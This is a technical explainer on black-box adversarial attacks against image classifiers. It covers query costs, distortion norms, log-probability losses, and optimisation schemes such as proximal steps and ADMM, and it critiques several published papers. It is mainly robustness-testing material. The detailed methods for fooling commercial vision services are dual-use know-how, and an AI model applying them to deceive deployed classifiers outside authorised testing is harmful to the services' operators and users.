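# Black-box adversarial attacks that separate the queried loss from the known distortion

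## What can be computed and what must be queried

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a class, such as "horse" or "cat". An adversarial example is a picture changed slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong class, while a person would still give the right one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, dates early attacks of this kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to produce such examples for neural networks. They defined a number that measures how close the model is to the wrong answer and followed its gradient, the direction in which that number changes fastest.

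That method needs a white-box setting, in which the attacker can inspect the model and differentiate it. In a black-box setting, such as a classifier rented out over the internet, a tester can only send in images and use the answers to work out how easily the model fails. Each answer takes a query. But the tester knows exactly how they changed an image, so they can compute the size of the change without querying the model. Some black-box attacks take advantage of this by handling the model's answers and the size of the change separately, with a different tool for each.

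### Images, targets and feedback

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, which testers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. For Inception-v3, a network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, d is 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203. The model computes a probability P_j for each class j and answers with the class that has the highest probability. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) gives the formal definition. The attacker starts from an original image x0 that the model classifies correctly and adds a perturbation δ, also a list of d numbers.

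An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a class t that the attacker chose in advance. This is strictly harder, since an attack that gets a horse classified as a cat fails if t was "truck".

Vassilev and colleagues sort black-box attacks by what a query returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's probabilities or similar confidence scores. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label. Commercial services do not always fit this scheme. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that Google Cloud Vision gave scores for only a few top classes, and that those scores did not add up to one. Photo-tagging apps such as Google Photos gave labels without scores. An attacker can use fewer queries by building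 adversarial examples on a surrogate model, a local stand-in for the target, and hoping that they also fool the target. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2021) survey these transfer attacks in *Back in Black*.

A query budget is the largest number of queries an attack may use on one image. Time or money can set this limit. Ilyas and colleagues gave the example of Clarifai's image-moderation service, which charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400.

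An attack needs far more queries, and so costs far more, when the model returns less information. The same researchers ran targeted attacks on an Inception-v3 classifier and let each number in the image change by at most 0.05. When the attacker saw all the probabilities, 99.2% of attacks succeeded, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker saw only the top label and its probability, 93.6% succeeded, with a median of 49,624. With the top label alone, 90% succeeded, with a median of about 2.7 million. This last result is based on 100 images, and the other two on 1,000. At Clarifai's price, the median attacks would cost roughly $28, $119 and $6,500.

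Attacks since then have needed fewer queries. Vassilev and colleagues call the number of queries the primary challenge in black-box settings, and say that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. If a tester's attack wastes queries and fails within its query budget, the model looks more robust than it is. In *AutoZOOM*, Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) gave this as a reason for designing more efficient attacks.

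### Four sizes for one perturbation

Researchers commonly use four measures of how much an image has changed, and these can give very different results. The table compares altering a single number in a CIFAR-10 image with adding a faint haze over the whole image.

| Size | What it measures | One number changed by 0.5 | All 3,072 numbers changed by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many numbers changed | 1 | 3,072 |
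| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.5 | 30.72 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The haze and the single altered number are nearly the same size by ℓ2. The single number is fifty times larger by ℓ∞, and the haze is about sixty times larger by ℓ1. These distances don't measure which change a person would notice. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced a very widely used white-box attack. In it, Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric measures human perceptual similarity perfectly, and they left the search for a good one to future work.

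Publications also scale distortion differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. *Foolbox* (2017), a Python toolbox for robustness tests, computes a mean squared distance, which is the squared ℓ2 size divided by d. Zarzecki and Arabas divide the ℓ2 size by the square root of d. The haze in the table, which has an ℓ2 size of 0.55, would be 0.0001 by the first measure and 0.01 by the second.

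### The general problem

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*, put the whole task into one statement. Find the δ that will

minimise f(x0 + δ, t) + γ D(δ)

subject to x0 + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f is the queried loss, a number computed from the model's output that falls as the attack nears success. D is the distortion, or the size of the perturbation, which Zhao and colleagues mostly measure with the squared ℓ2 norm. The weight γ ≥ 0 sets how heavily distortion counts relative to the loss. The first constraint keeps every pixel value within the valid range from black to white. The second limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε.

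Both ε and D limit the perturbation, but ε restrains only the largest change to any one number. Ilyas and colleagues used ε alone, which is the case γ = 0. For an Inception-v3 image with ε = 0.05, a perturbation that changes one number by 0.05 and a perturbation that changes all 268,203 numbers by 0.05 are both allowed, even though their ℓ2 sizes are 0.05 and about 26. Attacks built around ε also tend to use the full change it allows. The query-limited attack of Ilyas and colleagues keeps only the sign of each entry of its estimated gradient, so each step changes the numbers by equal amounts. According to Mahmood and colleagues, the ℓ∞ version of the Square Attack, a random search that adds coloured squares, produces a final image that differs from the original by exactly ε at each modified point.

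This hardly matters while ε is small. Zhao and colleagues describe the problem that arises when no attack succeeds at a small ε and the tester has to raise it. A large ε permits large changes everywhere, which can be plainly visible. The distortion term then penalizes every change, including those that do not help the attack.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they set ε to 1. Valid pixels cannot change by more than 1, so this limit had no effect and D alone kept the perturbation small. They chose this setting for a fair comparison with an earlier attack that had no ε. On ImageNet, they set ε to 0.05.

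The choice of D affects which perturbations the attack finds. Zhao and colleagues ran their attack on MNIST with D based on ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and every attack succeeded. The ℓ0 version changed 18.5 pixel values on average, while the ℓ2 version changed 483. The ℓ2 version had the smallest ℓ2 size, 1.93, but its ℓ1 size was 22.09, about twice the ℓ1 version's 10.5. One ℓ2 entry in their table looks wrong. The table lists an ℓ1 size of 12.6 and an ℓ2 size of 9.72 for the ℓ0 version, but when no change exceeds 1, the squared ℓ2 size cannot exceed the ℓ1 size, so the ℓ2 size should be at most about 3.5. Perhaps 9.72 is a squared value.

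### A loss made from probabilities

For an attacker who sees probabilities, Zhao and colleagues use the loss

f = max{ max over j ≠ t of log P_j − log P_t, −κ }.

The inner maximum selects the most probable class other than the target. The difference of logarithms measures how far the target's log probability is below that class's. Suppose the leading class has probability 0.7, the target has 0.2, and κ = 0. With natural logarithms, the loss is −0.357 − (−1.609), or about 1.25. If the attack brings both classes to 0.45, the loss is 0. If the target then rises to 0.6 and the other class falls to 0.3, the difference is −0.69, but the outer maximum keeps the loss at 0.

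The constant κ sets how far the target must lead its nearest rival. At κ = 0, any lead is enough. At κ = 0.5, the loss keeps falling until the target is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as probable as that rival. Attackers choose a large κ mainly for examples that must also fool a second model.

This form of the loss comes from *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which adapted it from the white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner. The original compares logits, the raw numbers from which the network computes its probabilities, and an outsider cannot read those. But a network with the usual softmax output computes each probability by exponentiating the logit and dividing by a total that all classes share. Subtracting one log probability from another cancels this total and leaves the difference between the logits. A score-based attacker can therefore compute the same loss as a white-box attacker, up to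 rounding, but does not have its gradient.

The logarithm also makes small gains in the target class's probability easier to detect. Chen and colleagues observed that a well-trained network very often gives one class nearly all the probability. If the top class has 0.999 and the attack doubles the target class's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the difference between the two probabilities falls only from 0.9989 to 0.9988, but the log loss falls from 9.21 to 8.52.

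For an untargeted attack, the loss is the log probability of the original class minus that of the most probable other class, again with a floor at −κ. An attacker who sees only labels gets much less information, because the loss then has only two values, one for success and one for failure.

Because of the floor, when κ is zero, f stays at 0 for as long as the target leads. The attacker can then lower the objective of the general problem only by reducing γD, so the best move is to shrink the perturbation until the target barely leads. An attack of this kind therefore first looks for a perturbation that succeeds and then reduces its size.

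If the weight γ is too large, a failed attack can minimize the objective. Suppose the loss at the original image is 1.25 and the smallest successful perturbation has a squared ℓ2 size of 0.2. With γ = 1, that perturbation lowers the objective from 1.25 to 0.2. With γ = 10, it raises the objective to 2, so leaving the image unchanged is better.

### What each term costs

To get one value of f, the attacker has to query the model with x0 + δ. The attacker has no formula to differentiate, so they have to estimate the slope by comparing values. The simplest way is to query with one number in the image raised by a tiny amount h, query again with that number h below its original value, and divide the difference in f by 2h. Chen and colleagues calculated that one full gradient for Inception-v3 takes two evaluations for each of 268,203 numbers, or 536,406 in total. At $2.40 per thousand queries,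 that costs nearly $1,290, and gradient descent typically needs hundreds of steps, each with a new gradient.

The attacker can compute the distortion D and its gradient without querying the model. If D is the squared ℓ2 size of the perturbation δ, its gradient is 2δ. Checking the constraints takes no queries either, nor does repairing a violation, which only requires clipping each number to its permitted range.

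Early score-based attacks included both terms in their objectives but made little use of the difference between them. ZOO minimised ‖x − x0‖₂² + c·f(x, t), the same trade-off with the weight on the loss, and Chen and colleagues remarked that the distortion term "can be absorbed as a part of f". AutoZOOM also added a distance to a weighted loss, and Tu and colleagues described estimating the gradient of the whole sum from its changes along random directions.

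How much accuracy is lost by estimating the gradient of D instead of computing it depends on the estimator. ZOO worked one coordinate at a time, and for a squared term the difference between a step up and a step down gives the derivative exactly, so its estimate for D was unnecessary but accurate. Random directions do lose information. An attacker who uses a single direction replaces the full gradient of D, which is already known, with its component along that direction.

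AutoZOOM nevertheless needed at least 93% fewer queries on average than ZOO to find a successful example or reach the same distortion. The savings came from using random directions and searching a smaller space of perturbations, not from separating the terms. If a later attack combines separation with random directions, comparing it with ZOO alone therefore cannot show which of the two reduced the queries. ZOO is also an easy baseline to beat. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, it took 15,631 queries to reach a first success in untargeted attacks and 2.11 million in targeted ones.

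Their method gives f and D separate copies of the perturbation and uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) to bring the copies into agreement. Zarzecki and Arabas still use an undivided objective. They combine a log-probability loss with the weighted squared ℓ2 size of the perturbation, and optimize the result as one black box with evolutionary algorithms and similar search methods. Each run keeps a population of 500 perturbations for up to 500 rounds, which allows 250,000 evaluations.

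A simple local search, run on the same images from many random starting seeds, ended at different perturbations of varying quality, so the problem evidently has many local optima. The distortion of the best example found is therefore an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure, because another run or a better attack may find a closer one.

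## Choosing how to combine the two terms

Approaches to minimising f + γD differ in how much they use the attacker's knowledge of the distortion term D. The table lists six, ordered roughly from least to most use of D's formula, except that the nested problem comes last because it answers a different question.

| Approach | What the attacker must be able to do with D | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
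| Search the whole sum | compute its value | a D that is hard to differentiate, or a simple baseline |
| Exact gradient of D | differentiate it | squared ℓ2 distortion |
| Hard limit | find the nearest permitted perturbation | testing a model at one fixed distance |
| Proximal step | minimise it plus a squared distance | ℓ0, ℓ1 or mixed distortion |
| ADMM | minimise it plus a squared distance | the same distortions, when f needs a solver of its own |
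| Nested problem | compute its value for any set of weights | one perturbation for many images |

### Searching the whole sum

The simplest approach gives a search method the value of f + γD for each perturbation it tries, and nothing else. Zarzecki and Arabas did this for untargeted attacks. They scored each perturbation by

−log P_c(x0 + δ) − α‖δ‖₂²,

where c is the correct class, and looked for the highest score. Minimising the negative of this score is the general problem with f = log P_c, and α is the distortion weight that the general problem calls γ. Every number in δ had to stay between −ε and ε.

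They ran seven ready-made search methods with default settings against a small CIFAR-10 network and ResNet-18, a standard ImageNet network. One was a classical evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of perturbations and repeatedly mixes and mutates the better ones. Four were versions of differential evolution, which builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. The success rates are all multiples of 1/77 on CIFAR-10 and 1/20 on ImageNet, so the tests apparently used 77 CIFAR-10 images and 20 ImageNet images.

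The limit ε made the most difference. With α = 0.1, the evolutionary algorithm fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 2.6% of images at ε = 0.01, 61% at ε = 0.1 and 97.4% at ε = 0.2. On ImageNet the figures were 0%, 90% and 100%.

The effect of α is harder to explain. These are the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 0.2 for the evolutionary algorithm and for SHADE, a version of differential evolution that adjusts its own settings. Distortion here is the ℓ2 norm divided by √d, averaged over successful attacks.

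| α | Evolutionary: success | Evolutionary: distortion | SHADE: success | SHADE: distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.1% | 0.111 | 55.8% | 0.119 |
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 0.112 | 89.6% | 0.118 |
| 1 | 92.2% | 0.111 | 76.6% | 0.101 |
| 10 | 75.3% | 0.106 | 72.7% | 0.082 |
| 100 | 63.6% | 0.101 | 71.4% | 0.084 |

Adding a distortion penalty raised the success rate from 57% to 97%, which is odd because the penalty contains no information about the classifier. The evolutionary algorithm's distortion did not fall, which counts against Zarzecki and Arabas's suggestion that a moderate α pulls the population towards perturbations that cross the decision boundary with less distortion. Every CIFAR-10 run at α = 0 either succeeded almost immediately or never did. A fault in those runs could produce this pattern, so they make a poor baseline.

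The results for large α show that this approach wastes the known formula for D, which immediately gives the direction that reduces distortion. At α = 100 and ε = 0.2, the evolutionary algorithm's best scores averaged −579, while the unchanged image always scores at least 0, because it has no distortion and −log of a probability is never negative. Each run starts from uniform random noise between −0.2 and 0.2, which has a distortion of 0.115. Although each run could test up to 250,000 perturbations, the successful perturbations still had a distortion of 0.101.

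Anyone reusing these α values should check the code first, because the reported scores fit a penalty on the unsquared ℓ2 norm, not the squared norm in the formula. At α = 100 and ε = 0.01, the evolutionary algorithm's successful perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of about 0.29. The average score was −28.85, which is consistent with the penalty of about 29 from the unsquared norm, whereas the squared norm would give a penalty of about 8.

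Zarzecki and Arabas found that their local search gave varied results from different seeds. They took this as evidence of many local optima, meaning perturbations that no small change can improve. The search raises one randomly chosen number at a time, keeping each change that does not lower the score, until the label is wrong. It then reduces each changed number as far as it can while keeping the label wrong.

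Such a search can end at different points even when the problem has a single optimum. For example, if a model misclassifies an input whenever two numbers in δ add up to at least 0.5, the smallest perturbation by ℓ2 is (0.25, 0.25). But the search could end at (0.3, 0.2) or (0.5, 0), because reducing either number alone would restore the correct label. Neural networks probably create many local optima, but this experiment cannot show that they do.

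An attacker can also estimate the gradient of the whole sum. Ruan, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle*, added a weighted ℓ1 distortion to an untargeted attack loss, with a weight of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.25 on CIFAR-10. They trained a small recurrent network on attacks against 100 images to turn noisy gradient estimates into steps. On 100 new images, the network lowered the objective faster than hand-designed zeroth-order methods did. But the method still estimated the slope of the ℓ1 distortion unnecessarily, since that slope is +1 for every positive number in δ and −1 for every negative one.

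Searching the whole sum makes sense if D is a program that scores visible change and has no convenient gradient, but the attacker can do better when D is one of the four common sizes.

### Using the exact gradient of the distortion

If D is the squared ℓ2 size, its gradient is 2δ. The attacker can estimate only the gradient of f, call the estimate g, and take the step

δ ← δ − η(g + 2γδ),

where η is the step size. They then clip each number to its permitted range.

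Separating the two terms saves no queries, but it keeps estimation error out of the distortion part of the step. With 20 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image, the typical error in an estimated gradient is about 12 times as long as the true gradient.

The step can still overshoot if η or γ is large, because the distortion part multiplies δ by 1 − 2ηγ. With η = 0.2 and γ = 10, this factor is −3, so the step flips the perturbation's sign and triples its size instead of shrinking it.

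Other distortions cause different problems. The gradient of the ℓ1 size pushes every nonzero number towards 0 by ηγ, however small the number is. If ηγ = 0.01 and f is flat, a number at 0.004 jumps to −0.006, then back to 0.004, and never settles at 0. The ℓ0 size only counts changed numbers, so its gradient is 0 wherever it exists and can't help reduce the distortion.

### Replacing the distortion term with a limit

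A tester may only want to know whether a model fails within some distance r. They can then drop D from the objective and solve

minimise f(x0 + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ r and x0 + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

After each step on f, the attacker projects δ, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted perturbation. For an ℓ∞ limit, they clip each entry of δ to [−r, r]. For an ℓ2 limit, they multiply δ by r/‖δ‖₂ if its norm exceeds r. Clipping any pixels that then fall outside the valid range cannot make the perturbation longer, but the result may not be the nearest permitted perturbation.

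Setting a fixed limit on the distortion is the natural choice for reporting accuracy at a standard limit, and it leaves no weight γ to tune. The query-limited attack of Ilyas and colleagues works this way. But once a perturbation is inside the limit, the objective doesn't favour a smaller one. To estimate the smallest distance at which the model fails, the tester has to repeat the attack with different limits. Seven rounds of halving narrow a range of 0 to 1 down to less than 0.01, and each round needs its own queries. If a round fails because the attack was too weak, the search continues in the wrong half of the range.

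Zhao and colleagues use both devices, keeping D in the objective alongside the limit ε.

### Taking a proximal step

A proximal step can deal with distortions that have kinks or jumps. The attacker first takes an ordinary step on the queried loss, which leads to the point a = δ − ηg. They then choose the new perturbation z that minimises

γD(z) + (1/2η)‖z − a‖₂².

The first part keeps the perturbation small, and the second keeps it near a. For common measures of perturbation size, a formula gives the solution without any queries.

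For the squared ℓ2 size, the proximal step gives z = a/(1 + 2ηγ), which always shrinks the perturbation without flipping its sign. With η = 0.2 and γ = 10, it divides a by 5, whereas the exact-gradient step multiplied δ by −3. For the ℓ1 size, the proximal step sets small numbers to exactly 0, so they stop jumping back and forth. A hard limit can be imposed by making D equal 0 inside the limit and infinity outside it, in which case the proximal step is the projection onto the allowed region.

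In *Faster Gradient-Free Proximal Stochastic Methods for Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2019) applied this to a single perturbation that had to fool the classifier on ten MNIST images of the same digit. Their D was the squared ℓ2 size plus 0.001 times the ℓ1 size. Each step used only five of the images, so the estimated gradient depended partly on which five were drawn. To reduce this noise, they corrected each new estimate using a record of earlier gradient estimates covering all ten images, a technique called variance reduction.

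The two corrected methods lowered the objective in fewer iterations than an earlier proximal method without the correction. But each iteration needs 1,568 loss values per image if the gradient estimate varies every pixel separately, and only two if it uses one random direction. The uncorrected method with pixel-by-pixel estimates beat both corrected methods with random directions, so in this test an accurate gradient estimate mattered more than variance reduction.

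Huang and colleagues proved that with pixel-by-pixel gradient estimates, the error shrinks in proportion to d/T after T iterations. With random directions, their bound includes a further error that does not shrink with T. The proofs assume that f is smooth and D is convex, but the attack loss has kinks where the leading class changes, and the ℓ0 size is not convex, so the proofs do not strictly cover these attacks. They also guarantee only that the method reaches a point where it stops making progress, which may be a perturbation that fails to fool the model.

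A later method needs fewer queries per round. Rando, Traoré and colleagues (2025), in *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences*, estimate a full gradient once per round and then take several cheaper steps along random directions at right angles to one another. Such directions do not repeat each other's information. For n images, m steps, b images per step and ℓ directions, a round takes

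n(d + 1) + 2mb(ℓ + 1)

values of the loss. With ten MNIST images, ten steps, five images per step and 20 directions, that is 9,950. By the cost formulas that Rando and colleagues give, Huang's method would take 15,880 with random directions and 172,480 with pixel-by-pixel estimates.

They also tested universal perturbations on MNIST, for the digits 4, 9 and 1, with a budget of ten million evaluations. Their method reduced the classifier's accuracy faster than the earlier proximal methods did.

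These savings matter most when one perturbation has to work on many images. For a single Inception-v3 image, the full gradient at the start of a round would take 268,204 queries, enough for more than 12,000 steps of an attack that uses 21 queries per step. A tester who attacks images one at a time is better off with the plain proximal step and a gradient estimate from a few random directions.

### Giving each term its own copy

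Zhao and colleagues go further and separate the two terms completely. They give D its own copy of the perturbation, z, and require the copies to agree:

minimise f(x0 + δ, t) + γD(z) + I(z) subject to z = δ.

The term I(z) is 0 if z satisfies the pixel range and the limit ε, and infinite otherwise. This formulation is equivalent to the general problem, since z and δ must be equal in any solution.

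ADMM turns the requirement z = δ into two extra terms. One is a squared penalty with weight ρ > 0. The other uses a multiplier u, a list of d numbers that records how hard each pair of entries in z and δ has to be pushed together. The result is the augmented Lagrangian:

L(z, δ, u) = f(x0 + δ, t) + γD(z) + I(z) + uᵀ(z − δ) + (ρ/2)‖z − δ‖₂².

Completing the square combines the last two terms into

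(ρ/2)‖z − δ + u/ρ‖₂² − ‖u‖₂²/(2ρ).

The final piece does not depend on z or δ, so the attacker can ignore it when updating either. Each round then has three updates.

**Update z.** With δ and u fixed, f is a constant and drops out. The attacker solves

z ← the minimiser of γD(z) + I(z) + (ρ/2)‖z − a‖₂², where a = δ − u/ρ.

This is a proximal step, so it needs no queries.

**Update δ.** With the new z and the old u fixed, D and I drop out. The attacker solves

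δ ← the minimiser of f(x0 + δ, t) + (ρ/2)‖δ − b‖₂², where b = z + u/ρ.

All the queries go here. Zhao and colleagues save most of them by taking one estimated-gradient step instead of solving this problem fully.

**Update u.** The attacker adds the remaining disagreement:

u ← u + ρ(z − δ).

If an entry of z is larger than the matching entry of δ, the multiplier for that pair rises. In the next round this lowers a, which pulls z down, and raises b, which pulls δ up.

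A one-variable example illustrates the updates. Let f = (δ − 1)², D = z², γ = 1 and ρ = 2, with no limits on z. When δ = z, f + γD is smallest at 0.5. The z-update gives a/2 and the δ-update gives (1 + b)/2.

| Round | a | z | b | δ | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

The copies are equal after two rounds, and further rounds don't change them. If the attacker kept u at 0 and relied on the squared penalty alone, the copies would settle at different values, z = 1/3 and δ = 2/3. Real attacks take many more rounds because f is not a simple curve and the attacker has only noisy estimates of its slope.

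The attacker can replace the method that updates δ without changing the z-update. Zhao and colleagues try both gradient estimates and Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each query from a statistical model of earlier answers. This separation adds a setting, ρ, and a second copy of the perturbation to monitor. The queries use δ, but only z has to obey the limits, so before reporting a success, a tester should send x0 + z to the model and check that the attack still works.

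It is unclear how much the separate copies help when the attacker uses gradient estimates. A plain proximal attack would use the same known formula for D as ADMM and could use the same estimator for f. Zhao and colleagues compared ADMM with several other attacks, but not with a plain proximal attack. The proximal step is the simpler place to start unless a tester needs a special solver for f.

### Nesting one problem inside another

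All of these approaches use weights or limits that the attacker fixes in advance. A nested, or bilevel, formulation also searches for the weights. Nazari, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Regret Guarantees for Online Zeroth- and First-Order Bilevel Optimization*, apply one to a stream of images, with a single perturbation for each batch. The inner problem finds the perturbation:

δ*(w) = the minimiser of f_train(δ) + ½ Σ exp(w_i) δ_i².

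The outer problem chooses the weights:

minimise f_held-out(δ*(w)) over w.

Here f_train and f_held-out are average attack losses on two separate sets of images. Each number in the perturbation has its own distortion weight, exp(w_i), so the attack can penalize changes to some pixels more than changes to others.

To improve the weights, the attacker needs to know how the best perturbation would move if a weight changed. Nazari and colleagues calculate this from second derivatives of the inner objective. They estimate all the derivatives from function values, including those of the distortion term, which they could have computed exactly. For example, raising w_i changes the inner objective's slope with respect to δ_i at a rate of exp(w_i)δ_i, and the attacker already knows w_i and δ_i.

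In five runs on MNIST, the version with adaptive step sizes reduced accuracy further than attacks with fixed weights, but nesting made the attack slower. The largest change to any pixel grew during the runs but stayed below 4, which Nazari and colleagues describe as minor. Their pixel scale runs from −5 to 5, so a change of 4 is 40% of the distance from black to white.

The outer objective contains no distortion term, so weights stay high only if they help the perturbation work on the held-out images or if the limits on w keep them high. This formulation suits a tester who wants one perturbation to work on images it was not built from, but it is a poor choice for finding the smallest change that fools one image. The theory behind it also assumes that the inner problem is strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but a neural network's attack loss may not be.

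In ADMM, the z-update and the δ-update alternately minimise the same function, L. A nested problem has two objectives, and the attacker can properly evaluate the outer one only at a solution of the inner one, as is also true of nested searches over surrogate models. ADMM is therefore not a nested method, although both are loosely described as having an outer and an inner part. The number of loops in the code does not distinguish them, because an ADMM program may run many small steps inside its δ-update, while Nazari's algorithm, which is nested, updates the perturbation and the weights once each in a single loop.

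### Choosing the weight γ

If γ is too large, the attack stops at a perturbation that does not succeed. This can happen even when a successful perturbation has a lower objective than the original image. Suppose the loss falls linearly from 1.25 at the original image to 0 at a perturbation whose squared ℓ2 size is 0.2. With γ = 5, the objective is 1.25 at the original image and 1 at the successful perturbation. But its minimum, about 0.86, is five-eighths of the way between them, so the attack stops there. In this example, γ has to be below 3.125 for the successful perturbation to have the lowest objective.

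When the distortion weight γ is too large, the loss falls at first and then levels off above 0, and the distortion also stops changing. A robust model or a poor gradient estimate can produce a similar curve. The tester can check by running the attack again with γ = 0 and the same ε. If that attack succeeds, γ was probably too large.

If γ is too small, the attack succeeds but leaves distortion that it could have removed. With κ = 0, the loss is flat once the target class leads, and each proximal step then divides the perturbation by 1 + 2ηγ. At ηγ = 0.005, halving the perturbation takes 70 steps, or 1,470 queries at 21 per step. At ηγ = 0.0005, it takes about 14,600 queries. If distortion is still falling when the queries run out, that is a sign that γ is too small. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues plotted, distortion rose from 0 until the first success and then fell. A tester should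 look for the point where distortion levels off after that fall, and should save the smallest successful perturbation, because a later step may lose the target label.

When the weight α is too small, more queries will not always remove the extra distortion. The loss that Zarzecki and Arabas use has no lower bound, so it keeps decreasing as the probability of the correct class falls, even long after the label has changed. With a small α, even the optimal solution therefore has more distortion than necessary.

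In their white-box attack, Carlini and Wagner find the weight by binary search, running a new optimisation for each value. In a black-box attack, every one of those runs uses queries. Trying a few weights on a small set of images and then fixing one for the full test uses fewer, though the trial queries still count toward the total.

Published weights are only a rough guide. Zhao and colleagues set γ to 1 for MNIST and ImageNet and to 10 for CIFAR-10, and give no results for other values. They also varied ρ, using 10 for MNIST, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. With squared ℓ2 distortion, and before any clipping, the z-update multiplies a by ρ/(ρ + 2γ), which is 0.83 on MNIST, 0.990 on CIFAR-10 and 0.998 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 attack uses ten times the weight of the MNIST attack but shrinks the perturbation far less in each round, so a tester who copies γ has to copy ρ too.

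## Solving the distortion step

The solution of ADMM's z-update depends on which distortion D the attacker chooses. Zhao and colleagues divide the objective by γ and solve

minimise D(z) + (ρ/2γ)‖z − a‖₂²

subject to x0 + z ∈ [0, 1]^d and ‖z‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here a is δ − u/ρ, as before. Only the ratio γ/ρ matters in this step. Doubling both weights leaves the answer unchanged.

### One small problem per number

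The squared distance ‖z − a‖₂² and the ℓ0, ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 sizes are all sums with one term for each number in the image. The limits also apply to each number separately. If a pixel value is 0.98 and ε is 0.05, the attacker can raise it by at most 0.02 or lower it by at most 0.05.

No term links one number to another, so the attacker can solve for each number separately. An Inception-v3 image gives 268,203 one-variable problems, and the attacker can solve them all with the same short formula.

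From here, a and z are single numbers, and h is the most that z may rise. With the MNIST settings (γ = 1 and ρ = 10), the objective for a value z is its distortion plus 5(z − a)².

For **squared ℓ2**, the cost is z² + 5(z − a)². Its slope, 2z + 10(z − a), is 0 at z = a/1.2. In general,

z = ρa/(ρ + 2γ).

Every number shrinks by the same proportion, so none becomes exactly 0 unless it started there.

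For **ℓ1**, the slope of |z| is 1 for positive z and −1 for negative z. If z is positive, the slope of the whole objective is 1 + 10(z − a), which is 0 at z = a − 0.1. This solution is positive, and therefore valid, only if a is above 0.1. If a is between −0.1 and 0.1, the objective increases in both directions from 0, so z = 0 is best. The general rule, called soft thresholding, moves a towards 0 by γ/ρ, stopping if it reaches 0.

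For **ℓ0**, any change costs 1, however large it is. If the attacker changes the number at all, they should therefore use z = a, at a cost of 1. Leaving it at 0 costs 5a². Changing it is cheaper when a² > 0.2, or in general when

a² > 2γ/ρ.

The attacker keeps a whole or drops it. Here the threshold is about 0.447.

The **elastic net** distortion is D(z) = ‖z‖₁ + (β/2)‖z‖₂², a weighted sum of the ℓ1 norm and the squared ℓ2 norm. The attacker applies the ℓ1 rule and then divides the result by 1 + γβ/ρ.

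The table gives the results before any limits apply, with β = 1 for the elastic net.

| a | Squared ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.067 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

The ℓ2 and ℓ1 rules agree at a = 0.6, where one sixth of a equals 0.1. Below 0.6 the ℓ1 rule removes more, and above it the ℓ2 rule does.

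### When clipping gives the wrong answer

The attacker can apply the limits by clipping each answer to its permitted range. Clipping gives the exact constrained minimum for squared ℓ2, ℓ1 and the elastic net because their objectives are convex. A convex function of one variable never decreases as z moves away from the minimum, so if the minimum lies above the upper limit h, the best permitted value is h.

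The ℓ0 penalty is not convex, because it jumps by γ as soon as z leaves 0. Suppose a = 0.6 and ε = 0.05. The threshold rule keeps 0.6, since 0.36 is more than 0.2, and clipping reduces it to 0.05. The objective is then 1 + 5 × 0.55², or about 2.51, compared with only 5 × 0.6² = 1.80 at 0. The clipped value is worse because it incurs the full penalty of 1 but is only slightly closer to a.

In their appendix, Zhao and colleagues compare the unclipped a² with 2γ/ρ. If the attacker then clips the result, as the appendix does for ℓ1 and the elastic net, the formula gives 0.05 in this example, which is wrong. The correct order is to clip a first, call the result c, and keep c only if

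a² − (a − c)² > 2γ/ρ.

With these weights and h = 0.05, a would have to exceed 2.025 before a change was worthwhile.

The mistake can only occur when the permitted change is smaller than the threshold √(2γ/ρ). With the ImageNet weights that Zhao and colleagues used for squared ℓ2, γ = 1 and ρ = 1,000, the threshold is 0.045, just below their ε of 0.05. The mistake could therefore affect only pixels with values within 0.045 of black or white. The problem would be much bigger with ε = 0.05 and the MNIST weights, because clipping would be wrong for every a between 0.447 and 2.025.

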